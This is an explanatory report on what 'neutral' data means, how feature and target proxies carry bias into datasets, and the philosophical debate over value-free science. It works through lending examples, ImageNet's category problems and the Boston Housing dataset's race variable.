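# Claims of neutrality in data, and how proxy variables bring bias into datasets

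## What do neutrality, protected attributes and proxies mean?

In data work, a proxy is a variable that stands in for another one. Many banks, employers, hospitals and courts feed records about people into statistical models that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, treatment or bail. The builders of these systems often call the records, or the systems, neutral. Critics reply that other variables can be proxies for race, sex or disability even when nobody recorded those, and that the recorded outcomes may be poor proxies for what people wanted to know. Some of this dispute is about facts, but much of it comes from people using "neutral", "proxy" and "bias" in different senses.

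*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes a case in which a bank builds a system to predict default from twenty years of loan data. The data contain nothing about skin colour, but they show that people from one postcode often defaulted, so the system predicts default for new applicants from that postcode. If postcode correlates with racial origin, a bank that acts on these predictions harms people of a certain origin, even though its data don't record race.

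### The parts of the lender's table

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines most of the basic terms in plain language. A dataset is a collection of data, commonly a table like the lender's. The features are the input variables, here income, postcode and loan size. The label is the value to predict, here whether the borrower repaid. A model is a mathematical construct that takes inputs and returns an output. The lender's model might be a formula that turns an applicant's features into a probability of default.

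In machine learning, an algorithm largely derives that formula. During training, it searches the past rows for patterns that connect features to labels and produces a model whose predictions match the known labels as closely as possible. Researchers usually write *X* for the features, *Y* for the label and *Ŷ* ("Y-hat") for the model's prediction.

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) uses the example of a parole board that wants to know which prisoners a court will convict again within five years. The board must have the features before it decides, but the label is only available five years later. Similarly, a lender can read an applicant's income and postcode on the application form but must wait to see whether the applicant repays. The lender therefore judges today's applicants by records of what happened to earlier borrowers.

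A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law restricts different treatment. Which characteristics count depends on the country and the kind of decision. For credit in the United States, the FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a chapter in a bank regulator's manual for its examiners, lists race or colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the exercise of certain consumer rights. The law does not always forbid using these characteristics. For example, a US lender may use age in a statistically sound scoring system if it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. Computer scientists often write "sensitive attribute" instead, which Google defines more loosely to cover characteristics that may deserve special consideration for legal, ethical, social or personal reasons.

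Postcode is not on the US list.

### Three claims inside the word "neutral"

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the US Congress in 2018 that the company delivers search results "in a neutral way". A year earlier, the data scientist Cathy O'Neil had written that "there is no such thing as a morally neutral algorithm". *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) collects both remarks and several more on each side. It is hard to say who is right without knowing what each speaker means by "neutral". A lender who calls its table neutral could mean any of three things.

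In one sense, data are neutral if they record the world accurately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* calls this faithfulness to facts and treats it as the most natural idea of objectivity. For the lender, it means the incomes are correct, the postcodes are current and every recorded default happened.

Neutrality can also mean unawareness, where the makers left protected attributes out of the model's inputs. The name comes from "fairness through unawareness", researchers' term for the hope that leaving these attributes out makes a model fair. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, call the approach ineffective because the remaining features contain much of the same information in another form.

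The last is value-freedom, which means that the makers' own values did not shape the work. Under what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the value-free ideal, scientists should keep moral, personal, social and political values out of gathering evidence and assessing theories as far as they can. They may still prefer accurate or simple theories, since accuracy and simplicity are supposed to point towards the truth. Phillips-Brown applies the idea to algorithms, arguing that a system is neutral only if values outside its aim play no role in its results. Many photocopiers, for instance, will not copy banknotes. Protecting the currency is a worthy value, but it lies outside a photocopier's aim of copying, so those machines do not copy neutrally.

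Any one of the three claims can be false while another is true. Suppose the lender has checked its data, found every entry correct, and has no race column. It can claim accuracy and unawareness. But someone had to decide how late a payer must be to count as a defaulter. If the finance department chose ninety days over thirty because the lower default figure would please investors, the data are not value-free, even though every entry is correct under that definition. Or suppose that clerks at one branch post payments a week late, so the table shows missed payments that never happened. The data are then inaccurate, although there is still no race column and neither politics nor profit influenced the error. A lender that added a correct race column to its inputs would keep accuracy but lose unawareness.

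Unawareness is probably the claim that misleads people most. When a lender says "We do not use race", it can be true that its model has no column for race. But listeners tend to think the lender means that the columns it does use contain no information about race, which may well be false.

None of these claims is a claim of fairness. Phillips-Brown imagines a search engine that breaks ties in relevance by ranking the pages of Black-owned businesses above those of white-owned ones. The engine is not neutral, because a value other than relevance decides the order, but the practice may well be fair. A perfectly neutral engine, if one could exist, would not break ties this way, so it would be unfair wherever fairness required doing so.

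### Three jobs for a proxy

In the lender's case, postcode is a feature proxy, an input variable that carries information about a protected attribute. A single column can carry this information, and so can a combination of columns that each look harmless alone. Ceccon and colleagues give the name on a CV as an example of a single feature that reveals gender, and a person's browsing history as an example of a combination.

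The phrase is still ambiguous, as Tschantz shows with two sentences. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" describes a statistical association, meaning that knowing the postcode helps you guess the race. "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" describes how the model works. The lender's postcode column can reveal race as soon as it enters the table, before anyone has trained anything, but a model uses it only when its predictions depend on it. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) draws the same distinction and holds that the capacity to reveal a protected attribute is not enough for proxy discrimination. For example, a modern machine-learning algorithm could probably predict skin colour from a photograph, but that doesn't establish what any particular system does with photographs.

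A target proxy is a recorded outcome that people use as the label in place of what they want to predict. Often they want to predict a construct, something nobody can observe directly, such as need, risk or ability. The lender wants to know how creditworthy an applicant is, but its label is past defaults, which also reflect redundancies, illnesses and the ninety-day rule. Similarly, Tschantz's parole board cares about reoffending but has data on reconviction. Some reoffenders never get caught, and courts sometimes convict innocent people.

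A target proxy can seem unrelated to any protected attribute and still disadvantage a group if it measures that group less accurately than others. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of an employer who wants software to find good employees and defines "good" as "rarely late". If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, they will be late more often because of traffic and bad public transport. The software will then rate them lower even if they do the job better.

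People who check for discrimination may use an imputed attribute, which is a protected attribute estimated from other data because the records lack it. Say the lender's compliance officer wants to know whether the company approves Black and white applicants at similar rates, but the data has no race column. As of December 2024, according to the FDIC, US lenders could not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex except in certain cases, such as legally required monitoring or a self-test. (The regulation behind this rule is unsettled. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports a lawsuit over the removal or narrowing of three of its protections.) So the officer estimates each applicant's race from surname and address, including the same postcode that raised the concern about the model, and compares approval rates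 using those estimates. Some of the estimates will be wrong, and those errors carry over into the comparison.

People occasionally use "proxy" in reverse, for a protected attribute that stands in for something unprotected. For example, a lender might assume that a young woman's income will soon drop because women her age often have children. The US credit rules that the FDIC summarises forbid this. Tschantz notes that the mathematics is the same in both directions, but the intuitions often flip. "Proxy" does not have this reversed meaning in the rest of this report.

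Proxies are common in measurement, and calling a variable a proxy is not in itself a criticism. Google's *Datasets*, a lesson for people learning to build models, gives the example of a company that wants to send helmet coupons to bicycle owners but has no column for bicycle ownership. It does have a column for recent bicycle purchases, which is a decent substitute, though some people buy bicycles as presents. The lesson calls such labels "always a compromise" and adds that some are close enough to be useful, which seems right, since the direct label often does not exist.

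Feature proxies are at least as common. Tschantz warns that there are so many ways to measure an association that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and flag many features as proxies, including some with only a weak link to the protected attribute. It is better to start with the strongest links, or with features that show other signs of trouble, such as an effect on who gets approved. Even a strong link doesn't prove that a feature doesn't belong in the model. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who point out that criteria relevant to a decision sometimes also reliably predict group membership. For a lender, income could easily be one of these criteria. Whether anyone has done wrong depends on how closely the proxy tracks the protected attribute, how the lender uses it and, ultimately, legal tests that differ between jurisdictions.

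### Two meanings of "bias"

Statisticians use "bias" to mean systematic error, which shifts results in one direction and does not average out. Suppose the lender's software records every applicant's income five per cent too low. The income column is biased in this sense, and the lender should fix it, but the error does not change how applicants rank by income or single anyone out.

In ordinary speech, and in most arguments about algorithms, "bias" means unfair disadvantage. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) distinguishes this sense from another, following Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, whose 1996 paper on computer systems called unfair disadvantage "bias of moral import". Roughly, a system has this kind of bias when it denies people something good or gives them something bad on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds.

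Unfair disadvantage can arise without any error, as Stinson shows with alphabetical order. In US census data from 2000, 6.8 per cent of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75 per cent of white people. In the 2020–21 school year, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, then fell behind in hiring teachers, so the classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late, even though their names were spelt and sorted correctly. Stinson also recalls invigilating a university mathematics exam in the room for the end of the alphabet, where all but one of the roughly 80 students with Z surnames were Asian. The sorting was as lopsided as in Toronto, but it did not disadvantage the students because their room had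 the same desks, paper and lighting as the others.

From here on, "bias" by itself means unfair disadvantage to a group, and "statistical bias" means systematic error. The established term "label bias" combines the two meanings, referring to systematic error in recorded outcomes that is worse for one group than for another. If the branch where clerks post payments late serves a mostly Black district, the lender's column of recorded defaults has label bias, and a model that predicts that column well will reproduce its errors.

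## Can data and technical work be neutral?

A lender can check the claims of accuracy and unawareness against its own files, but value-freedom is harder to check. Scholars have argued about it since at least the early twentieth century, when the sociologist Max Weber wrote about it. Its defenders know that researchers have political opinions but want them to keep those opinions out of their findings, mostly because of the consequences in a democracy if they don't.

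### The case for neutrality

Governments often act on scientific advice. *In defence of the value free ideal*, by the philosopher Gregor Betz (2013), argues that elected institutions should choose a society's goals, and that a handful of experts will partly choose them instead if their moral views have shaped the findings. Similarly, a patient comparing two treatments can't weigh the risks by their own values if the researchers have already weighed them without saying so.

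W. E. B. Du Bois, the Black American sociologist and civil-rights campaigner, also defended the ideal of value-free science on democratic grounds. Liam Kofi Bright explains in *Du Bois' democratic defence of the value free ideal* that Du Bois thought science needed the ideal to keep the public's trust. Du Bois's example counts against the view, held by some critics, that the ideal suits only people who are content with society as it is.

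The evidence is often not enough to answer a question. Betz advises scientists to report the uncertainty rather than resolve it, following the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. The IPCC's guidance sorts knowledge into six states, from quantities whose workings scientists barely understand to those for which they can give a full probability distribution. Each state calls for a different kind of statement, so scientists who know only an order of magnitude should report only that. Politicians then decide how much risk to accept.

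People can also want fixed rules without believing that the rules are free of values. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, the historian Theodore Porter (1996) traces the appeal of numerical rules to distrust. A government could appoint experts to decide how much income tax each person should pay, and Porter grants that they might do better than the tax code. But different places would soon get different treatment, and people would suspect the experts of abusing their power.

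A 1936 law required the US Army Corps of Engineers to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could begin. Power companies and railways, which resented competition from public dams and canals, sent representatives to congressional hearings to challenge the Corps's figures. The Corps also fought openly for more than a decade with a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, over a large dam that both wanted to build on the Kings River in California. The two agencies counted benefits differently and got contradictory answers. Officials increasingly turned to uniform methods, which meant each agency gave up the freedom to use its own.

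A uniform method is usefully neutral between the two agencies, but it isn't value-free, because someone still has to decide what counts as a benefit. Porter similarly writes that accountants' routine calculations involve many "surreptitious acts of judgment".

Algorithms can follow rules more strictly than any accountant. *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020) starts from how hard it is to detect discrimination by people. A loan officer who turns down a Black applicant can point to the applicant's short work history, and may sincerely believe that was the reason. Nobody can rerun the meeting with a white applicant. An algorithm needs far more exact instructions than a person, because someone has to specify which outcome it should predict, from which inputs and which past cases. An auditor with access can read those specifications, change one input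 and see whether the answer changes. A fixed formula also gives the same answer to the same application every time, whereas a tired loan officer may not.

The ability to inspect algorithms is a good reason to use them only if somebody actually inspects them. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that algorithms, as currently used, can increase the risk of discrimination. A model that an auditor could in principle examine does little for an applicant if the lender keeps it secret. Consistency can also spread harm, since a flawed model repeats its mistake at every branch, while a prejudiced loan officer harms only the people that officer sees. None of this shows that algorithms are neutral. Inspection is useful because their specifications contain choices, some of which may be bad.

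### How much evidence is enough?

Critics of the value-free ideal often point out that scientists choose their topics for moral reasons, or that scientists are only human. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, found these complaints too weak. A defender can reply that choosing a topic comes before the science starts, and that human failings are something scientists should try to minimise. Rudner wanted an argument that applied to the scientific method itself:

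1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious, morally, a mistake would be.

It follows that scientists make value judgments as part of their job. Rudner compares two factory tests. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient, but we could be much less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

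The lender faces the same choice when it turns predictions into decisions. Suppose its model gives an applicant a probability *p* of defaulting. A default costs *L*, and turning away someone who would have repaid costs *G*. Approving the loan has the lower expected cost when *pL* is less than (1 − *p*)*G*, or when *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If a default costs the lender $9,000 and a lost customer costs it $1,000 in profit, the cut-off is 10 per cent, and the lender refuses an applicant with a 15 per cent risk. If the lender also counts the harm to the good borrower it refuses, and values that harm at $2,000, *G* rises to $3,000 and the cut-off to 25 per cent, so the same applicant gets the loan. The lender cannot determine from loan data whether it should count that harm.

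A defender of value-freedom can accept all of this but say that it concerns lending policy, because the analyst's job was to estimate the 15 per cent and management chose the cut-off. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), replies that researchers also take risks earlier, in work that managers and ministers do not see.

Douglas's main case is research on whether dioxins, a family of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. Toxicologists dose some rats, leave others alone and compare the number of tumours. Since undosed rats get cancer too, the researchers must decide how big a difference to treat as real. A strict standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more genuine harm, which leads to weak regulation and harms public health. A lax standard does the reverse, and industry pays for unnecessary rules. A larger study would reduce both errors, but one two-year study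 of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million at 1990s prices.

Even counting tumours can require judgement. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a dioxin study that became central to regulation. Pathologists have evaluated its slides of female rat livers at least three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and at the paper industry's request in 1990. Their tumour counts differed. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review could not agree on classifications and resorted to majority votes. The state of Maine then relaxed its dioxin rules. Hiding which slides came from dosed rats would normally protect against biased counting, but it could only partly work here because the livers from the two higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning.

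Douglas shows that the pathologists had to lean one way or the other on borderline slides and could foresee who would suffer if they were wrong, and concludes that they had a duty to consider those consequences. The slides don't prove that anyone's politics changed a count, since pathologists can honestly disagree and had adopted new categories for liver abnormalities between the counts. Anyone who later uses the table of tumour counts sees only the numbers, not the judgements behind them.

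### Can scientists hedge their way out?

Betz agrees that the argument works if scientists have to give plain answers, such as "dioxins cause cancer" or "this dose is safe". But they can hedge by reporting how the result changes with the error threshold, or by saying only that some outcome is consistent with what they know.

Rudner had already considered a version of this reply, in which the scientist only reports a probability. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 15 per cent accepts the hypothesis that it is 15 per cent, which could also be wrong. Douglas later made a similar point about statements of uncertainty, arguing that it takes a moral judgment to decide that the remaining doubt is too small to matter. Betz thinks scientists can hedge further than this argument allows. If they keep weakening a claim, they eventually reach one as certain as "coal burns", and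 nobody needs to weigh the moral consequences of being wrong about that.

Betz seems right that such claims exist, but it is less clear that they are enough for the people who need advice. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a direct reply to Betz, argues that even the IPCC has to "translate" claims. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise concludes that science advisers must make value judgments for deep-seated practical reasons. A full report would also have to show the result under every reasonable combination of choices, and twenty choices with two options each give more than a million combinations. Betz admits that scientists may lack the resources to find and report every uncertainty, but says that an ideal can be worth approaching even if nobody reaches it.

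This advice is useful to people who make datasets. If a lender counts a loan as defaulted once it is ninety days late and publishes only a yes-or-no "defaulted" column, it builds that rule into the data. If it published the number of days late instead, users could choose their own cut-off. The advice helps much less with automated decisions, because a loan application must be approved or refused however uncertain the prediction is, so somebody has to choose a cut-off.

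In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Gabbrielle Johnson criticises the assumption that values affect only the data that go into a machine-learning system and the decisions people make with its output. Machine learning generalises from a limited number of past cases, so more than one model may fit them, and any model may be wrong about the next case. Designers therefore need reasons beyond the data to choose one model over another, and Johnson argues that some of those reasons involve values.

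Johnson's main example is software that predicts whether someone will reoffend. A false alarm can lead to a harmless person being kept in prison, and a miss can lead to the release of someone dangerous. A designer who trains the model to make as few errors as possible has in effect decided that the two errors are equally bad. Johnson thinks public arguments about whether these systems are fair largely repeat Rudner's argument.

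### Situated knowledge, raw data and politics

Other critics focus less on how much evidence is enough than on who collects it and why. They often have in mind what the philosopher Thomas Nagel called the "view from nowhere", a picture of the world that does not depend on anyone's perspective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, part of its appeal is that we could use such a picture to settle disputes between people who see things differently, if it existed.

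Donna Haraway, a historian and theorist of science, argued against the idea of a neutral observer in *Situated Knowledges* (1988). She argued that everyone observes from some position, with a particular body, training and instruments, and therefore sees some things and misses others. She called the claim to see everything from nowhere a "god trick", which hides the observer's position and makes it hard to hold the observer responsible. She concluded that knowledge is "situated" and that researchers should say where they are looking from. For example, a lender's records show borrowers only through their dealings with the lender, such as applications and missed payments. The records may not show that a borrower missed a payment because an employer paid wages late.

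*"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* (2013), a collection of essays edited by the media historian Lisa Gitelman, makes a similar argument about records. Before collecting data, someone has to decide what counts as an instance, which categories to use and how to record the information. Data are therefore already interpreted when an analyst opens the file. According to research surveyed in *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), people who build machine-learning datasets often forget this. The argument is sound, but entries in a category that somebody chose can still be correct, as with the lender's ninety-day rule.

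Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) is about machines and buildings. Its most famous example is a set of low bridges on Long Island, which Winner says the planner Robert Moses designed to keep out buses, and with them the poor and Black people who relied on buses. Historians have since disputed that story. Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester is more useful here because it doesn't depend on anyone intending harm. University researchers in California developed a machine that made harvesting cheaper but that only large farms could afford, and most of the state's tomato growers left the business. A technology that works exactly as promised can still favour some people over others if it only suits those who already have money or land.

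In *Data Feminism* (2020), Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein ask who has the power to collect data. They describe María Salguero, who maps killings of women in Mexico from press reports and other sources because the official records are inadequate. Institutions with money count what matters to them, so a gap in the records may reflect their priorities rather than an absence of harm.

*Data Science as Political Action* (Green, 2022) goes furthest, arguing that trying to stay apolitical is itself a political stance, and a fundamentally conservative one. Roughly, Green reasons that data scientists who only do what clients ask help maintain existing arrangements, which benefit some people at others' expense. Green is also suspicious of projects for "social good", which tend to assume without argument that small improvements are the right kind. If "political" means affecting who has power,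 Green is probably right about most data science that institutions use. But work can have political effects even when politics did not influence its findings. A correct count of evictions, for example, is the same whether it helps tenants, landlords or neither.

### Which claims survive?

In *Values and the Conduct of Science* and related work, the philosopher Hugh Lacey (1999) splits value-freedom into three claims. Impartiality means accepting a theory only because it does well, by the most rigorous standards available, on criteria such as fit with the data and explanatory power. Neutrality, in Lacey's narrower sense, means that people with very different values can all put the accepted theories to good use. Autonomy means that outside values do not direct the research.

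The claim of autonomy is the easiest to refute. Lenders collect data to make money, Dow paid toxicologists to study a chemical that mattered to the company, and states decide which deaths to record. D'Ignazio and Klein's argument and most of Green's depend only on this point.

Lacey's neutrality does little better. Lacey illustrates the problem with two questions about farming. The first is how to get the largest possible crop under conditions that farmers can reproduce widely. The second is how to grow food so that everyone in a region eats well, local people keep control and the environment lasts. Both are scientific questions with answers that depend on evidence, but they need different research. If only the first gets funding, science will produce true results that mainly help agribusiness. Winner's harvester fits the same pattern, as does the lender's table, which may predict losses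 very well but be almost useless to a housing group that wants to know who never applied because they expected a refusal. Lacey's remedy is to fund more kinds of research, so that people with other values also get results they can use.

Impartiality is harder to refute. Haraway and Gitelman show that knowledge is partial and depends on categories, but a partial answer to a question can still be correct. Lacey lets values influence which questions researchers ask and which methods they adopt, but not how they judge the answers. Rudner, Douglas and Johnson challenge this exclusion by arguing that values help to set the standard of proof. A defender of Lacey could reply that the standard should always be as high as possible, and that scientists should withhold judgment until the evidence meets it. That works for questions that can wait, but a regulator who waits for near-certainty about dioxin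 leaves people exposed to it in the meantime, and a lender who waits has in practice refused the loan.

So it is reasonable to demand impartiality of well-established findings and of entries that are correct under a stated definition, but decisions that people must make on weak evidence cannot be impartial. None of these arguments addresses unawareness.

### Does anything go?

Even if values enter into all data, it doesn't follow that all data are just somebody's opinion. People sometimes draw that conclusion, but the main critics of neutrality reject it. Haraway thinks relativism repeats the "god trick" of claiming to see everything from nowhere, because someone who treats all positions as equal also avoids taking responsibility for one. Douglas points out that wanting something to be true is still not a good reason, in science, to conclude that it is.

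Douglas's distinction between direct and indirect roles explains why. Values play an indirect role when people use them to decide how much evidence to require, given the consequences of being wrong. They play a direct role when someone believes or reports something because they want it to be true. In the earlier example, the lender raised the cut-off from 10 to 25 per cent out of concern for good borrowers, but the applicant's estimated risk stayed at 15 per cent. A manager who edited the payment records to get the same applicant approved would be using a value in place of evidence. The indirect role also matters less as the evidence becomes more certain, because there is less chance of error to weigh.

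A chemical company that asks for near-certainty before anyone calls its product harmful can say that it is merely demanding strong evidence. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* calls the value-free ideal "dead and buried" in machine learning and says the open problem is how to tell legitimate values from illegitimate ones. It proposes judging the possible dividing lines by whether they suit the context. That sounds sensible, but it will not by itself settle a dispute between a company and its neighbours about which line suits their context.

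Many critics add that researchers become more objective when they state their values and standpoint. Rudner said in 1953 that objectivity required scientists to be precise about their value judgments, since nobody can control judgments made unconsciously. Feminist philosophers who work on "standpoint theory" go further and recommend starting research from the lives of people with little power. A team is unlikely to question an assumption that all its members share, but someone in a different position may notice it at once. Suppose the lender's analysts all have monthly salaries and read late payments as a sign of carelessness. A colleague who has lived on irregular shifts might ask whether the due date falls just before payday. The team can then compare late payments across due dates to test this suspicion, which could still turn out to be wrong.

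A standpoint is thus a source of hypotheses and criticism, and nobody has to believe a claim because of who made it. Stating a standpoint does little good if no one with a different view reads it, or if the company ignores their objections. Openness may also lose some trust, which was Du Bois's worry, because people who dislike a researcher's stated values may dismiss the results. Betz notes that critics who think value-free advice leads to worse policy have offered no detailed evidence, and whether disclosure gains or loses trust is also an empirical question. But claims of neutrality can also do harm. Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2022) warn in *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* that when people assume a technical system is neutral, they may never investigate whether it is biased.

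## Which human choices shape a dataset before a model is trained?

Before any model used the lender's table, people chose its purpose, its borrowers, its columns and the meaning of "defaulted". People who download a dataset rarely see these decisions. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) proposed tracing them for widely used datasets by asking how and why people made each dataset and whose values influenced what they collected. The main decisions concern a dataset's purpose, the people it includes, its categories, what it measures, who labels it and which records to delete. Projects often go back and forth between these decisions.

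### Purpose and people

Whoever sets a dataset's purpose decides which question the data should answer, and may simply assume that the data can answer it. Paullada and colleagues describe a 2020 German contest in which language-processing systems had to reproduce a ranking of students by IQ scores and grades, using only short texts the students had written. In setting this task, the organisers implied that a few lines of writing contain enough information to predict an IQ score, and that IQ is worth measuring. A system could do well even if neither assumption were true, because models often pick up accidental patterns.

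Dataset makers then decide whom to include, and they often use whatever data is easiest to get. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) lists 15 public datasets that researchers use to test whether models are fair. All but one come from the United States or Europe, and one of the credit datasets holds German records from 1973 to 1975. A method that passes a fairness test on those records could still treat borrowers in Nigeria today unfairly.

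In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) studied how people who make image datasets describe their choices. They collected 487 datasets from computer vision, the branch of machine learning that deals with images and video. They selected the 13 with more than 4,000 citations and a sample of 100 others, then read the papers, websites and slides that documented them.

Many dataset makers said they had avoided bias, but they disagreed about how to do it. The team behind PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs for recognising objects, used people's personal photos and called the result unbiased because vision researchers had neither taken nor selected the pictures. The team behind VAIS, a set of ship images, distrusted pictures from the web because people tend to upload the attractive ones. Both had a point, since personal photos avoid researchers' preferences but still reflect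 those of the photographers. Only one of the 113 datasets had documentation that linked unbalanced data about social groups to discrimination.

Some people do not want to be in a dataset. One team that wanted pictures of faces before and after plastic surgery found that patients were unwilling to share them, so it took such pictures from the web. Only five of the 100 datasets that contained people included any mention of an ethics review.

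### ImageNet's categories for people

Much of the progress in computer vision relied on ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs in thousands of categories. Its makers took the categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges them from general to specific. They collected candidate pictures for each category and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to check them. The makers claimed that ImageNet had the "most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world".

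ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that includes slurs and other insults. Labeling a stranger's photograph with a slur applies it to that person, whereas a dictionary entry records how people use the word. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) calls this kind of inheritance one of ImageNet's main challenges, since a dataset takes on the limitations and unquestioned assumptions of the classification it borrows.

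In 2019 Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen examined ImageNet's person categories and found racial slurs, misogynistic terms and other insults attached to millions of pictures of people. ImageNet's creators responded by removing some of the person categories. Tiny Images, a set of 80 million small pictures, had taken its categories from WordNet, as ImageNet had. After Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported slurs in Tiny Images, its creators withdrew the whole dataset.

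Deleting slurs was probably the easiest repair. An inoffensive category can still make no sense for photographs, because a picture can show that someone is holding a violin but not that they are in debt. The removal also left in place ImageNet's limit of one label per picture, although many pictures show several things. The workers mostly confirmed that an object was visible somewhere in the picture, so some labels refer to something in the background, according to research that Paullada and colleagues survey.

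Another team tried to rebuild ImageNet by following its documented procedure and using pictures from the same period, but the new dataset had different statistical properties. Most of the difference came from how the team combined several workers' answers into one label. If a picture counts as a "dog" only when nearly every worker agrees, the dataset will contain mostly obvious dogs. A lower threshold also lets in blurred and half-hidden dogs, and the same model will score worse on those.

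### Boston Housing and the variable B

In 1978 the economists David Harrison and Daniel Rubinfeld published a study of how much households would pay for clean air. They treated the price of a house as a function of its features and surroundings, and estimated how the price changed with air pollution when everything else stayed the same. Their data, from the Boston area in the early 1970s, have 506 rows, with columns including crime, rooms per dwelling and nitric oxides.

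One column concerns race. There was a reason to include it, because white families who moved to the suburbs might have been avoiding Black neighbours rather than dirty air, and nobody can separate the two explanations without data on both. But Harrison and Rubinfeld did not simply enter the Black share of each town's population. They entered

*B* = 1000(*Bk* − 0.63)²

where *Bk* is the Black share as a proportion. A town with no Black residents gets 396.9. The value falls to zero at 63 per cent, then rises to 136.9 for a town where everyone is Black.

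Harrison and Rubinfeld based the formula on the assumption that house prices would fall as the Black share rose from a low level, if white people regarded Black people as undesirable neighbours. At very high shares, they expected "market discrimination" to push prices up again. Scikit-learn's documentation page *sklearn.datasets.load_boston* describes this more bluntly as an assumption that racial self-segregation raised house prices. *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset*, an article from the fairness-assessment software project Fairlearn, points out that the economists gave no basis for the 63 per cent turning point and no evidence that the relationship had this shape. An analyst who fits a straight-line model to *B* can estimate how much it matters but cannot move the turning point.

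Squaring also loses information. A town that is 43 per cent Black and one that is 83 per cent Black both get a *B* of 40, and any value below 136.9 could come from two shares of Black residents. In 2019, M. Carlisle tried to trace the column back to the census but could not match some of the values to the original figures.

Another column measures the "lower status" share of the population. It averages the share of adults who had no high-school education and the share of working men whose jobs counted as labouring. Both figures could be accurate, but calling these people "lower status" is a judgement about class.

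Scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, then included the dataset for practice, a use its makers had not planned for. Many tutorials and research papers used it to demonstrate or test methods for predicting prices. Few of these users cared about air pollution. An economist who wants to isolate the effect of pollution has to account for racism in the housing market, but according to Fairlearn, a model that only predicts prices gets a better score for reproducing that racism.

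In July 2017 a user asked for the dataset to be replaced and called column *B* racist. Gaël Varoquaux, a maintainer, refused. He argued that all data about society reveal its inequalities and that avoiding such data hides problems instead of fixing them. Nunez-Iglesias (2017), in *Replacing the Boston Housing Prices dataset*, agreed that the data could be a "teaching moment" but noted that none of the library's tutorials mentioned the column. Varoquaux's general point seems right, but *B* is a poor choice for that lesson because students cannot always tell from it how many Black people lived in a town.

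By October 2020, contributors had removed the Boston housing dataset from scikit-learn's examples and tests. The maintainer Olivier Grisel leaned towards keeping it available with a note on its ethical problem. Nunez-Iglesias (2020), in *About the Boston housing prices dataset*, agreed but wanted users to see a warning whenever they loaded it. The maintainers deprecated the loading function in version 1.0, decided to remove it in version 1.2, and recommended housing data from California or Ames, Iowa, instead. Fairlearn still offers the Boston data for teaching and shows a warning by default.

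### Labellers and cleaners

Many datasets need people to label them, for example by marking the pedestrians in a street scene. Earlier research on bad labels mostly blamed the labellers' prejudices. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, looked at who instructs the labellers. They spent several weeks at two labelling companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and interviewed 24 labellers, managers and computer-vision practitioners. They concluded that clients' interests and priorities shaped the labels far more than earlier work had assumed, and that people at every level tended to treat the clients' categories as natural.

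The researchers had picked companies with clear hierarchies partly because they expected power to be easier to see there, so it is unsurprising that they found it. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied a wider range of workplaces, including a company in Argentina and three online platforms in Venezuela that manage workers largely through software. They analysed 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews and found a similar pattern. Instructions reflected the clients' view of the world, and workers who badly needed the money had little choice but to follow them.

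One task asked workers to sort texts as "Sexually Explicit", "Suggestive" or "Non-Sexual". A worker who thinks a leaflet on contraception fits none of these still has to pick one. Clients have good reason to give instructions, since labels are of little use if every worker applies a different definition. But bias may come from the people who write the instructions, and a company that screens only its labellers for prejudice would miss it.

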